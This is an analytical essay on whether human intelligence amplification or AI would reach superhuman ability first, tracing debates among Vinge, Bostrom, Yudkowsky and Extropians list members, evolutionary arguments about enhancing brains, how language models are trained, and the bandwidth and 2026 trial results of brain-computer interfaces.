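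Readers of Bostrom's writings from these years could easily mistake a wish for a forecast. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) argued that superhuman AI would probably arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century, based on estimates of the brain's processing power and of when hardware would match it. In an FAQ entry on superintelligence, Bostrom wrote that transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome human limits, tend to want to become superintelligences themselves, and hope to do so by gradually augmenting their brains or by uploading. The two statements are compatible, but only the first bears on whether AI or augmented humans would come sooner.

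A similar caution applies to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), he wrote that people would eventually use nanotechnology to replace their brains entirely. That is an extreme form of direct enhancement, but "eventually" does not imply that it would come before AI.

### What Vinge's commentators disputed in 1998

In 1998 Hanson collected comments on Vinge's essay from thirteen people, including science-fiction writers, philosophers and Hanson himself. Vinge replied to each of them. He noted that in earlier conversations people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human. These commentators mostly attacked his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, and paid much less attention to his comparison between IA and AI.

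Two of the commentators did discuss the route to superintelligence. Max More, a philosopher who led the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation, thought it would most likely come from better integration of people and machines. He expected a surge of progress spread over years or decades. Bostrom thought that once the hardware was good enough, methods such as neural networks and genetic algorithms would probably produce AI within a few years. If the software proved very hard to develop, he thought the first superintelligences might be uploads. He agreed with Hanson about what would follow if AI was hard, but doubted that it was.

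Vinge's own replies leaned towards machines. He suggested watching how programmers built very large systems to tell whether the Singularity was approaching. Software might stall if they kept to predictable, step-by-step engineering, but superhuman intelligence was probably on its way if they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology. He proposed no similar test for brain interfaces. He also included with the replies a 1996 essay in which he had written that computers would probably attain superhuman power within thirty years. These remarks don't contradict his claim that IA was easier, but they make it hard to describe him as firmly committed to the view that augmented people would come first.

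### "IA vs. AI" on the Extropians mailing list

The Extropians were a transhumanist movement whose members argued about the future on a public mailing list. In July 1999 a member who posted as den Otter attacked Yudkowsky, then 19, for wanting to create a "seed" AI and hoping that it would treat people well. Den Otter thought this was reckless, even suicidal, and preferred to develop uploading and then upload everyone on the project at the same time, so that nobody could gain power over the rest. Paul Hughes (1999) agreed, and started a thread called *IA vs. AI*. He said he had been promoting IA all along, did not trust many AI researchers to have people's interests in mind, and seemed to be in a minority.

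Yudkowsky replied the same day with predicted dates. He expected nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, in 2015. He thought transhuman AI would be possible in 2020 and uploading in 2040, and that ordinary people would be able to upload in 2060. He labelled the dates "CRNS", for "current rate, no singularity", because they assumed no superintelligence would speed up progress. In a later post, he said he based the uploading date on a technical report by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle. He took the report to mean that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could copy one person by 2040, probably destroying the original brain.

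Given these dates, den Otter worked out that his plan required the group to avoid a nanotechnology war for 25 years and hold back AI for 20, which he called very hard but feasible. Yudkowsky pointed out that the group would have to stop anyone else from uploading early, and that its members would have to increase their intelligence in step after uploading. They would also have to keep trusting one another. If each of these five conditions independently had a 70% chance of holding, the plan would have about a 17% chance of success. Yudkowsky didn't make this calculation, but it illustrates why he thought the human route had too many preconditions. He would be satisfied if either AI or uploading succeeded, and den Otter was asking him to rule out AI, which he expected first.

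Yudkowsky gave some probabilities, which Hughes quoted in his reply. Yudkowsky put any one person's chance of being among the first six uploads at one in a billion, or 1% on extremely optimistic assumptions. His "extremely pessimistic" estimate of the chance that AI would be benevolent was 10%, so he concluded that working on AI was ten times better. Hughes accepted the figures for uploading but asked why anyone should expect AI to be benevolent.

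The weak point was the chance that the machine would be benevolent. By 28 July Yudkowsky was calling it a coin-flip, and a few days later he put it at 10% on some days and 70% on others. Den Otter also asked why there should be only six places for people to become superhuman, rather than 6,000. With six billion people in the world, 6,000 places would raise each person's starting chance from one in a billion to one in a million, and den Otter expected few people to compete for them. The comparison was uneven in any case, because it set one person's chance of becoming superhuman against everyone's chance of being treated well by a machine.

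Yudkowsky also argued that human minds were messy and had not evolved to tolerate changes to their basic architecture, so an upload that began to improve itself ran a high risk of going insane. He believed that nobody could faithfully turn a person into a superintelligence without help from an existing one, which would mean an upload could not be the first. Den Otter proposed testing the procedure on animals, then letting uploaded people try changes on slowed-down copies of themselves. Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind being killed afterwards. Neither had experimental evidence, since nobody had uploaded even an animal.

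Participants in the thread often conflated uploading with other forms of IA. Billy Brown (1999) told den Otter that uploading was much harder than its supporters realised, and that neural interfaces would bring the first gains in intelligence long before uploading did. Den Otter agreed, and explained that "uploading technology" was meant to cover all brain enhancements. That made the plan more gradual, but Brown gave no date for neural interfaces and did not compare them with AI.

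On 1 August Yudkowsky objected to the confusion. He strongly favoured IA, by which he meant "neurohacking", or altering the brain to make people more capable. Four days later, in *IA projects* (1999), he called it probably the easiest route to the Singularity in strictly technological terms. He argued that the brain is resilient and that an experimenter willing to accept casualties could do the work for a few million dollars. But the work was thoroughly illegal. He had also mentioned the time enhanced children would take to reach adolescence, and thought it would be cheaper to look for people with naturally unusual minds, who he hoped would then help to build AI. He therefore agreed with Vinge that IA was technically easier, but still expected AI to come first, because the law and the pace of human growth could delay IA for longer than AI would take to develop.

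List members also disagreed about whether brain enhancement was easy. In September 1999 Eugene Leitl argued that anything beyond wearable computers and displays would be about as hard as uploading, and that AI coded by humans would never matter. Robert Bradbury (1999) replied by citing news that researchers had made mice more intelligent by changing a gene. He thought people would probably connect their brains to external hardware before they uploaded, because brains already exist. He also doubted that anyone would recognise a program's behaviour as intelligent unless humans had guided its development.

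### Preference and prediction

Den Otter and Yudkowsky both expected AI to come first if nothing changed, so they disagreed less about the future than the tone of their posts suggests. On 24 July den Otter wrote that uploading was presumably harder than creating a conscious AI, that people should put extra effort into uploading for that reason, and that they should discourage attempts to build conscious machines. A week later den Otter conceded that the odds currently favoured AI, though a breakthrough in brain enhancement might change them. Den Otter wanted to change the order because a hostile AI might kill everyone.

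More also separated the two questions. He favoured augmentation because he wanted to become something better rather than be replaced by it, but he was unsure how much anyone could influence the relative pace of research. He contrasted himself with Moravec. Den Otter, a critic of Moravec, remembered a television interview in which Moravec seemed to sincerely believe it was right that machines would replace people, and took comfort in the idea that they would remember humans as their parents. This account is second-hand, but it fits Moravec's books, which describe robots as humanity's children.

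Den Otter and Yudkowsky disagreed on one factual question, whether effort could make IA arrive before AI. Den Otter argued that AI researchers were helping to create the odds they cited, and that IA could become the most likely path if some of the leading figures switched to it. Yudkowsky thought forecasters should first work out what would happen without their own intervention. On that basis he expected a nanotechnology war, then AI, then uploading. He worked on AI because it was the first desirable event on the list, and said he would have backed uploading if it had come earlier. He thought no amount of effort could close a 20-year gap.

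Yudkowsky's method is a good way to keep wishes out of a forecast, but he was too confident in the result. The 20-year gap was between two technologies that nobody had built, and one of the dates came from a single technical report. Den Otter was right that the order depended partly on where talented people chose to work, though a few mailing-list members could do little to redirect them.

The positions below also came from people who read and influenced one another. Hanson thanked Vinge, Moravec and More, among others, for comments on drafts of his 1994 paper, and in 1998 he organised the discussion of Vinge's essay. Counting how many of them favoured each order would therefore overstate the evidence.

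| Person | Year | Expected order | Stated reason | Strength of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988–1999 | Robots match people, then succeed them | Growth in computing power | Firm, with dates |
| Vinge | 1993 | IA is the easier road, but no firm order | Human minds already work | "Very likely" easier; no ranking by 2005 |
| Hanson | 1994 | Tools, then uploads, then AI or redesigned brains | Copying a brain takes less understanding than designing a mind | "Rather likely", if AI is hard |
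| Brooks | 1996 | Human-machine teams lead at every level of technology | People and computers have different strengths | Firm, with no end date |
| Bostrom | 1998 | AI, or uploads if software is very hard | Hardware will match the brain | Moderate |
| More | 1998–1999 | Integration of people and machines | None given for the order | Thought it most likely, and preferred it |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Machines match people, then people merge with them | Exponential growth in computing | Firm, with dates |
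| Yudkowsky | 1999 | AI, then uploads 20 years later | Uploading has too many preconditions | Very firm |
| Den Otter | 1999 | AI, unless researchers switch sides | Uploading is presumably harder | Conceded reluctantly; wanted uploads first |

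## The argument that building on the human brain is easier

Vinge gave his reason for calling IA the easier road in two sentences. In humans, he wrote, "the hardest development problems have already been solved", so it should be easier to build on what people already are than to work out what that is and make machines to match. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The human brain already solves the hardest problems of intelligence.
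2. Adding to a working system is easier than building a new one.
3. Building a new one requires first understanding what we are.
4. Therefore amplification reaches superhuman ability first.

Vinge himself claimed only that building on the human brain was easier. Step 4 follows only if people put comparable effort into both approaches and building on the brain stays easier all the way up to superhuman ability. That advantage may not last, because the easiest approach to start with can be a poor one for reaching the goal.

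### How the premises looked in 1993

In 1993 only brains could hold a conversation, find a way through a crowded room and learn an unfamiliar job. Chess programs already beat almost everyone, as Vinge noted, but no program had the everyday competence of a small child, and nobody knew how much computing power that competence required. At the 1992 workshop whose estimates Vinge used, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every 18 months, closing the smaller gap would take 15 years and closing the larger one 50. Vinge thought that if the larger figure was right, hardware might stop improving before it closed the gap, because engineers would be unable to automate the design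 work. Intelligence amplification didn't depend on settling this dispute, because it started from a living brain that already had the competence.

Ordinary engineering supports the idea that adding to something is easier than building it anew. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) pointed out in *The Wisdom of Nature* that fitting a car with new wheels for icy roads takes much less skill than designing a car. Evolution also supports the idea, since it produced the human brain by modifying an ape's, without a theory of intelligence. In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky noted that our ancestors' abilities jumped although selection pressure stayed roughly steady. He took this as a warning that AI might improve abruptly, but it is also evidence that changes to a working brain can bring large gains.

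Vinge offered two biological precedents, which he called conjectural. The biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that partnerships between organisms drive much of evolution, and the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an adjunct to something more primitive that was based on growing crystals. The crystals are an awkward precedent for IA because, if Cairns-Smith was right, the adjunct eventually replaced them, which would suggest that machines start as helpers and end up working alone.

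It seemed almost true by definition that people had to understand intelligence before they could build it, because a program was a list of instructions and somebody had to know what to write. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, assumed that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Nearly four decades later, the field still had no such description of common sense. Hanson's case for uploads started from the same difficulty. The belief lasted, and long after 1993 the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought people were much further from understanding how to build general AI than many pundits claimed. He wondered whether they were clever enough to do it at all.

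### Enlarging a bird

Yudkowsky used a comparison from aviation to challenge the idea that building on the human brain is easier, in a 2006 draft of his chapter that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published in Korean as *전세계적 위험에 인공지능이 미칠 수 있는 긍정적•부정적 영향*. He granted that building a Boeing 747 from scratch is hard, but asked whether it would be easier to stretch a living bird in small steps until it was as big and as fast as a 747. Every intermediate bird would have to fly, and the procedure could not kill or injure the animal.

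As a bird is enlarged, its weight grows faster than the area of its wings and the cross-section of its bones. Suppose a bird with a wingspan of one metre were made 60 times larger in every direction, giving it roughly the span of a 747. Its weight would grow with its volume, by a factor of 60³, but its wing area and bone cross-section would grow only by 60². Each square centimetre of bone and each square metre of wing would therefore have to support 60 times the weight. Lift rises with the square of speed, so the bird would have to fly √60 times as fast, or nearly eight times, to stay up, with muscles that make up no larger a share of its body than before. Reshaping the wings and thickening the bones would help up to a point, but well below the size of an airliner the bird would need different materials and an engine.

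Building machines that copied birds, a separate strategy from enlarging a live bird, did not work well either. Invention & Technology's *An Airplane Is Not A Bird* describes making controllable flapping wings as a task of "appalling difficulty". Designers succeeded with the propeller, whose turning shaft has almost no equivalent in living things. According to a University of Houston series on engineering, designers of robot arms similarly had to unlearn what they knew about their own elbows.

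The bird comparison refutes any general rule that adding to a working system is easier. It can't show that brains are like birds in this respect, because known physics limits a bird's size and nobody has derived a comparable limit for a brain. The comparison holds better for the conditions on the procedure, since a person has to stay alive, sane and able to function through every change. Yudkowsky pointed out that merely upsetting the balance of neurotransmitters can bring on schizophrenia and other disorders. Evolution could lose any number of individuals along the way, and AI developers can delete a bad version and start again.

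The case for amplification also depends on how large an increase in intelligence is wanted. In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky distinguished raising an average person to an IQ of 140 from raising a Nobel laureate beyond the human range. Since people with an IQ of 140 already exist, he asked whether the same time and money would be better spent finding a very clever person to work on the problem.

Vinge's intuition and Yudkowsky's could both be right, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the first improvement to a brain takes 1 unit of effort, and each further improvement of the same size takes twice as much as the one before. A machine takes 100 units to reach the level of an unaltered brain, and 1 unit for each improvement after that. Six improvements then take a total of 63 units for the brain and 106 for the machine, but seven take 127 and 107. In 1993 nobody knew at what level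 of ability the machine would start to take less total effort. The forecast that IA would reach superhuman ability first depended on that level being above the threshold for superhuman ability.

Yudkowsky chose the giant bird as a deliberately extreme example, and he was less sure of his conclusion than it suggests. He was not highly confident that AI designed to be benevolent would be easier or safer than human enhancement, and he said he might change jobs if somebody found an enhancement that was easy, safe and powerful enough to matter. He objected to people who assumed such a method existed.

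### Why evolution has not already done it

Evolution gives a more general reason to doubt that brains are easy to improve. If a simple change made people smarter without any drawback, a mutation would probably have produced it long ago and spread, because its carriers would have had more surviving children. A simple change that has not already evolved therefore probably has a drawback. Yudkowsky called this Algernon's Law, after the mouse in a Daniel Keyes story whose surgically raised intelligence does not last. It was also the title of his earlier guide to intelligence enhancement, which he mentioned in *IA vs. AI* (1999) to show den Otter that he did not oppose enhancement.

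Bostrom and Sandberg turned the argument into a test they called the evolutionary optimality challenge. Anyone who proposes an enhancement should be able to explain why people have not already evolved it. If there is no good explanation, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) updated the test in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*. In both versions, three kinds of explanation are satisfactory.

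**The environment has changed.** The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's body mass but uses about 20% of the body's energy, and around 60% in newborns. For people who were often short of food, a brain that needed more energy could be fatal. The birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head. Food is now plentiful in rich countries and surgeons can perform caesareans, so a change that once reduced people's chances of surviving might now be worth having. If energy use rises in proportion to size, a brain 10% larger would raise an adult's total needs by about 2%, or 40 kilocalories in a daily diet of 2,000.

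**People want different things from what evolution favours.** Natural selection favours traits that lead to more surviving offspring. Contraceptives pass the test easily, because selection would not have favoured a convenient way to avoid reproducing. Someone may also value mathematical ability far beyond what it contributed to raising children on the savannah.

**Evolution could not produce some useful enhancements.** It probably could not have made silicon chips to assist neurons, however useful they might have been. It can also get stuck when every small change reduces fitness. A smaller appendix is more prone to infection than a large one, so natural selection may be unable to eliminate the organ even if people would be better off without it. Evolution is also slow. By Bostrom and colleagues' figures, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% needs 9,200 generations to spread from one person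 in 10,000 to half the population, or 230,000 years at 25 years a generation.

The test also requires asking whether evolution could have produced the chip's effect by other means. Extra brain tissue might do the same job as extra memory on a chip, in which case one still has to explain why people did not evolve more tissue. The reason may be that a larger brain would have used too much energy or not fit through the birth canal, and then the chip passes the test. Even so, the enhancement can fail if the surgeon cannot get the chip and the neurons to work together.

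These exceptions leave room for real improvements, but mostly modest ones. Bostrom and colleagues put the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability at about 0.4. At that correlation, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average would score about six points above average on an IQ test. This does not show that enlarging someone's brain would raise their score by that much, and a six-point gain would still fall far short of superhuman intellect. Bostrom and colleagues also urged caution about stimulants that reduce the need for sleep, because nobody fully understands what sleep does for the brain.

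AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* cautions against treating the wide spread of human ability as a promising sign for enhancement, even though it seems to show that small biological differences make large intellectual ones. If the spread comes largely from harmful mutations that selection has not yet removed, it would exist whether or not designed improvements were easy. Repairing the damage in one brain may bring it up to the level of the best brains without offering a way to surpass them.

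Building on a working brain is therefore easier for some repairs and adjustments, but there is no good reason to think it stays easier all the way to superhuman ability. The evolutionary argument also counts more against enhancing brains than against building machines. The size of the birth canal and the amount of food a forager could find may have kept brains from growing, but neither limits a machine, and evolution never had the chance to try building one.

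### Ability without understanding

The claim that nobody could build an intelligent machine without first understanding intelligence had seemed the safest of the three premises, but it held up worst. Developers make today's AI systems mainly by training, in which a computer adjusts a very large calculation until its results fit many examples. In a language model, the calculation contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. Given the beginning of a passage, the model assigns a probability to each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next.

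Suppose the passage begins "The capital of France is", and a barely trained model gives "Paris" a probability *p* of 2%. The training program scores this prediction as *L* = −ln *p*, which comes to 3.91. Complete certainty in the right word would score 0. Calculus then shows, for every parameter *w*, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the score, and the program moves each parameter a little way in the direction that lowers it:

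new *w* = old *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. After one step, the model might give "Paris" 2.1%, for a score of 3.86. The program repeats this over trillions of words.

No one enters rules of grammar or facts about France. But predicting text often requires working something out. Predicting the last line of a sum takes addition, and predicting the next line of a computer program takes some grasp of what the program is for. Parameter values that do part of this work lower the score, so training tends to produce them. Engineers choose the general form of the calculation, the scoring rule, the text and the amount of computing power, but they don't design the resulting abilities. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a trained model, but they can't fully explain how it reaches its answers.

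The engineers do understand how to make a system learn. They also found that models improved fairly steadily with more parameters, more text and more computing power. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* compares doubts about neural networks with doubts someone might have had about early flying machines. Birds sense tiny eddies in the air and grow new feathers, but aeroplanes turned out to need neither ability. A character in the piece argues that size and training time seem to be the variables that matter for neural networks, and that the brain's other mysteries may matter as little as growing new feathers did for aeroplanes.

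In 1993 it was already possible to see that understanding intelligence was not strictly necessary for producing it, since evolution had done so without understanding anything. It was unclear whether people could find a comparable shortcut that took decades instead of hundreds of millions of years. Researchers were already training neural networks by adjusting parameters without such understanding, but on small problems. Vinge himself imagined that the breakthrough might surprise the people responsible, who would protest, "We were just tweaking some parameters". That is a fair description of training, and it is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that the builders of a thinking machine would have to figure out what we really are. The premise that they would need this understanding was a reasonable guess about what would prove practical, but Vinge held it less firmly than his argument required.

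Yudkowsky's position was also mixed. In the 2006 draft he argued that anyone who wants a bigger bird still has to learn aerodynamics, because nobody can reshape the essence of flight, even inside a bird, while it remains a mystery. He thought nobody could put that essence into an aeroplane until the mystery was solved, either. This proved wrong for intelligence, since developers have put a great deal of it into machines while much about it is still mysterious. But his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's collection acknowledged that opaque methods such as neural networks had "grown in power" through decades of tweaking. His nightmare was that such methods would together produce a powerful AI that nobody could make benevolent. He demanded understanding in order to build a machine safely.

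His point about the bird still holds for the brain. Nobody can improve on neurons, or copy them faithfully, without knowing what they do. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* notes that scientists partly understand what happens in a neuron within a second, but know little about processes that take more than about five seconds, which thinking also depends on. A training program can work without such knowledge by making billions of small corrections to a machine, since errors don't hurt the machine, but a surgeon can't do that to a patient. Ignorance about the mind has therefore held back direct enhancement more than it has held back AI.

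### Human writing as the raw material

A defender of Vinge could answer that present AI did build on human minds. Its training text was produced by a vast number of people, and contains languages that took millennia to develop, along with proofs, recipes, arguments, working programs and corrections of other people's mistakes. After the first stage of training, developers usually train the model further on sample answers that people have written and on judgements about which of two answers is better. On this view, the hardest problems had already been solved, and AI acquired the solutions from people.

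The premise that brains had already done the hardest part still holds. Programs have learned chess and Go to a superhuman standard from the rules alone, by playing against themselves, but those games have exact rules and a clear winner. Nobody has produced a system with comparable general knowledge and command of language without human writing. This reliance on human writing helps to explain why AI arrived when it did, because the Internet that Vinge hoped would join people and machines into one tool also gathered the text in a form that a computer could read.

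The rest of the argument still fails despite this reply, because a record of thinking is much easier to work with than a brain. Developers can copy it, filter it and run it through a machine thousands of times without endangering anyone. The people who wrote it also take no part in the work that follows. A mathematician who uses one of Euclid's theorems has learned from Euclid but is not working in a team with him. Similarly, a model that proves a theorem on its own is autonomous AI even if it learned algebra from textbooks. If learning from people were enough to count as amplification, almost any conceivable AI would qualify.

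Vinge came close to describing this middle way. He suggested composite systems that would rely on living things for guidance, or for features that people did not yet understand well enough to build in hardware. Human text supplied such features. But he pictured the living part as a working component, whereas most of the people whose writing trains a model have finished contributing before it runs.

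A machine trained on human writing can surpass people in some areas, so superhuman ability is not reserved for amplified people. A model that learns from specialists in every field already has broader knowledge than any of them. Developers also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as programs that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones, including methods that no person wrote down. By 2026 such systems were solving problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve.

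### What the argument still supports

Vinge's reasoning works best for tools. Suppose a piece of research has 20 steps and a machine can do 15 of them. The machine can't finish the research alone, but it is immediately valuable to a competent person who can do the other five steps. Machines can therefore be useful to people long before they are useful alone, and combining the two doesn't require understanding the brain. This is a good reason to expect practical benefits from amplification before autonomous AI, and those benefits did come first.

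This argument is a poor reason to expect amplified people to be the first to exceed the best humans across most intellectual work. Once the machine can also do the other five steps, the person adds nothing to the result. Amplified people would get there first, in Vinge's sense, only if they kept contributing something the machine lacked all the way to the superhuman level, and none of his premises gives a reason to expect that.

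The two approaches did not receive comparable effort either. Once training offered a way to turn money and computing power into ability, companies had a strong reason to pay for it. Brain enhancement offered no such method. By March 2025, as Aguirre (2025) noted in *Keep the Future Human*, investment in AI techniques and capabilities was running at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. This imbalance partly explains the order of events, but it arose partly because the two approaches differed in difficulty.

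The case for working on the brain now rests on safety rather than ease. tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, reports that Yudkowsky now suggests human intelligence amplification as a main way to avoid extinction by AI, provided that people can first delay AI. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, which accompanies his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people a step or two beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might learn to catch their own rationalisations and stop being overconfident about untested ideas. The hope is that such people could succeed where present researchers would fool themselves. This proposal keeps Vinge's premise that the human mind is a good place to start, and Yudkowsky's premise that somebody needs to understand what they are building. Its supporters want a delay because they expect AI to arrive first without one.

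## Brain interfaces, drugs and genes: why direct enhancement was slow

The best-known attempt to enhance people directly is Neuralink, a brain-implant company that Elon Musk founded in 2016. Musk hopes its implants will eventually let people live in symbiosis with AI, which Silicon Valley calls "the Merge", according to Vance's *The Merge*. In 2018 Musk said the obstacle was bandwidth, the rate at which information passes between a person and a machine: "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow."

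Musk's reasoning assumes that people think much faster than they can speak, type or read. If so, a direct link to a computer would let them achieve far more. The argument is attractive because nobody would have to improve the brain itself.

### From 10 bits per second to a million

Vinge had imagined links of 100 bits per second for stroke patients and about a million bits per second through the optic nerve. A 100,000-word book holds about 600,000 bits, at six characters a word, counting the space, and about one bit per character. English carries so little information per character because readers can guess most letters from the ones before. Sending the book would take nearly 17 hours at 10 bits per second, 100 minutes at 100, and 0.6 seconds at a million.

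That last rate is about what two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology found for human behaviour. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed measurements from most of the past century and concluded that people act at about 10 bits per second. They counted how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits each key. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second, which makes 10 bits per second at about one bit per character.

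Slow fingers don't seem to explain the low rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, cover their eyes and solve it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so someone who memorises one takes in about 65 bits. In one record solve of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds looking, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, and the rest turning the faces. If hand speed were what limited the rate, looking should have taken a much smaller share of the time. The record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards, which also needs no fast movement, was about 18 bits per second.

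### Whether the brain could use a faster stream

Vinge hoped an implant might carry a million bits per second. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve has a million fibres, each able to fire about 50 times a second and convey about 2 bits each time, which gives it a capacity of up to 100 million bits per second, a hundred times Vinge's figure. People already have a very fast input channel and use very little of what comes through it.

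Reading shows the same thing. Some apps flash the words of a text one after another in the same spot so that readers don't have to move their eyes, but readers still understand less as the words speed up. Keith Rayner and colleagues reviewed the research on speed reading in 2016 and concluded that people were unlikely to double or triple their reading speed without losing comprehension. Matt Angle runs Paradromics, which makes high-capacity brain implants, so he has a commercial interest in fast links. But he accepts in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that more sensory input is unlikely to make people think faster.

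The figure of 10 bits per second is only a rough average. At that rate a 100,000-word novel would take 17 hours to read, and nobody needs that long. Zheng and Meister list object recognition at 30 to 50 bits per second and reading at 28 to 45, which cuts the time for the novel to between four and six hours. They give two figures for speech, 13 and 39, mainly because the underlying studies treat different amounts of speech as predictable. But even at 50 bits per second the novel would take more than three hours, so the uncertainty does little to help the case for a million.

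The estimate also leaves out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could show much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). Angle makes a similar calculation for posture. If 14 groups of joints can each take 10 positions, and the body updates them 10 times a second, it takes about 465 bits per second to describe the posture. He argues that this richness is a large part of what it is like to be a person, and that someone who has lost movement or sight will want it back. That is a good reason to build better prostheses, but it doesn't suggest that a faster link would make anyone a better mathematician.

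A third objection is that every measurement comes from people using ordinary bodies, so a faster internal stream of ideas could go undetected. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, treats the size of any such stream as an open question. Zheng and Meister call the belief in it "the Musk illusion". They suggest that because people could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, they feel as though they could do all of them at once. Introspection is a poor guide here. People also feel that they see a whole room in sharp detail, although they see sharply only within a few degrees of where they are looking.

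Bits also measure the number of choices and not their value, which was a weakness of Ashby's definition too. A colleague who says "your second lemma is false" transmits only a few dozen bits but may save someone a month of work. Jiang points out that a few words can convey so much because speaker and listener already share a language, a history and a subject. A machine that supplied the right few dozen bits at the right moment could therefore make a person much more capable, but it could do so just as well through a screen or an earpiece as through a brain interface.

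An implant might let people think about several things at once. Scientific American quotes Meister saying that the gap between the senses and behaviour would be less puzzling if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits per second. Nobody knows why they can't. Without knowing that, engineers could add parallel trains of thought only by running them on a computer. The computer would then do most of the thinking, and the person would still learn the results one at a time. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, also quoted there, suspects that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

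### Implants in 2026

Implants now in trials pick up electrical signals from neurons in the parts of the brain that control movement. A computer records these signals while the patient attempts a known series of movements or sentences, and a program learns which signals go with which attempt. The program can then infer what the patient is trying to do. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* recounts that in 2006 the research consortium BrainGate reported that people with paralysis had moved a cursor this way.

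Few people have had one of these implants. Neuralink's *Updates* record the first operation in January 2024, three recipients by February 2025 and 21 by January 2026. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the company to start LINK, the country's first pivotal trial (one meant to supply the evidence for approval) of an implanted brain-computer interface. Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that Neuralink had more than 30 participants by then. It still could not sell the device. Live in the Future reports that China's regulator had gone further in March, when it approved an implant called NEO for adults with spinal cord injuries in the neck. Synchron, another American company, avoids open brain surgery by placing its electrodes inside a blood vessel, where they pick up signals from fewer neurons.

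Cursor control through brain implants has improved a great deal. In a 2017 Stanford trial, three people controlled a cursor at 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second in October 2026. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), a summary of the company's own announcement, reports that able-bodied people using a mouse manage 8 to 10. The rates are measured by having people pick targets on a screen. Correctly picking one square out of 1,024 every second equals 10 bits per second.

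Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes two BrainGate participants who typed by imagining pressing keys with their fingers, while a language model corrected the resulting letters. After as few as 30 practice sentences, the faster of the two reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong. Speech implants, which record from brain areas that control the mouth and throat while the patient tries to talk, are faster. In October 2026 Neuralink reported that one participant had reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with 5.8% of words wrong and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Huxiu's *Neuralink公布VOICE项目早期数据* (2026) compares this with 2023 results from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, and notes that Neuralink did not say whether 75 was an average or a peak.

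The last column below converts words to bits at Zheng and Meister's rate of 5 bits a word. It ignores errors, so it makes the less accurate systems look better than they are.

| Interface | Year | Words per minute | Words wrong | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, cursor | 2017 | – | – | 1.4–3.7 |
| Stanford, speech | 2023 | 62 | 23.8% | 5.2 |
| UCSF, speech | 2023 | 78 | about 25% | 6.5 |
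| BrainGate, typing | 2026 | 22 | 1.6% | 1.8 |
| Neuralink, speech | 2026 | 75 | 5.8% | 6.3 |
| Neuralink, cursor | 2026 | – | – | 11.3 |
| Able-bodied person with a mouse | – | – | – | 8–10 |
| Able-bodied person giving a talk | – | 160 | – | 13 |

For patients, reliability may matter more than speed. A man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, has used a speech implant from the University of California, Davis at home for 19 months. Huxiu puts his total at more than 3,800 hours (six to seven hours a day) and 180,000 sentences. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that he speaks through it with 99% accuracy and works full time.

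These results are remarkable, but all of them are therapeutic. Neuralink's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, used to operate a computer with a stick in his mouth, and has since gone back to college to study neuroscience. The implant gave him access to tools that other students already had. Nobody's reasoning or memory has been shown to improve in these trials, which were not designed to test this. Bloomberg's *Musk's Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025) reported that companies were testing implants only in people with medical conditions severe enough to justify brain surgery. Neuralink hoped to implant a healthy person by 2030, the last year of Vinge's forecast window.

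The cursor record is the only case in which an implant user has overtaken able-bodied people, but by the same arithmetic Licklider used, it would save little time. Suppose someone spends a tenth of the working day pointing and clicking. Raising the rate from 10 to 11.32 bits per second cuts that time by about 12%, or just over 1% of the day. Even if pointing took no time, the person would be only 11% faster.

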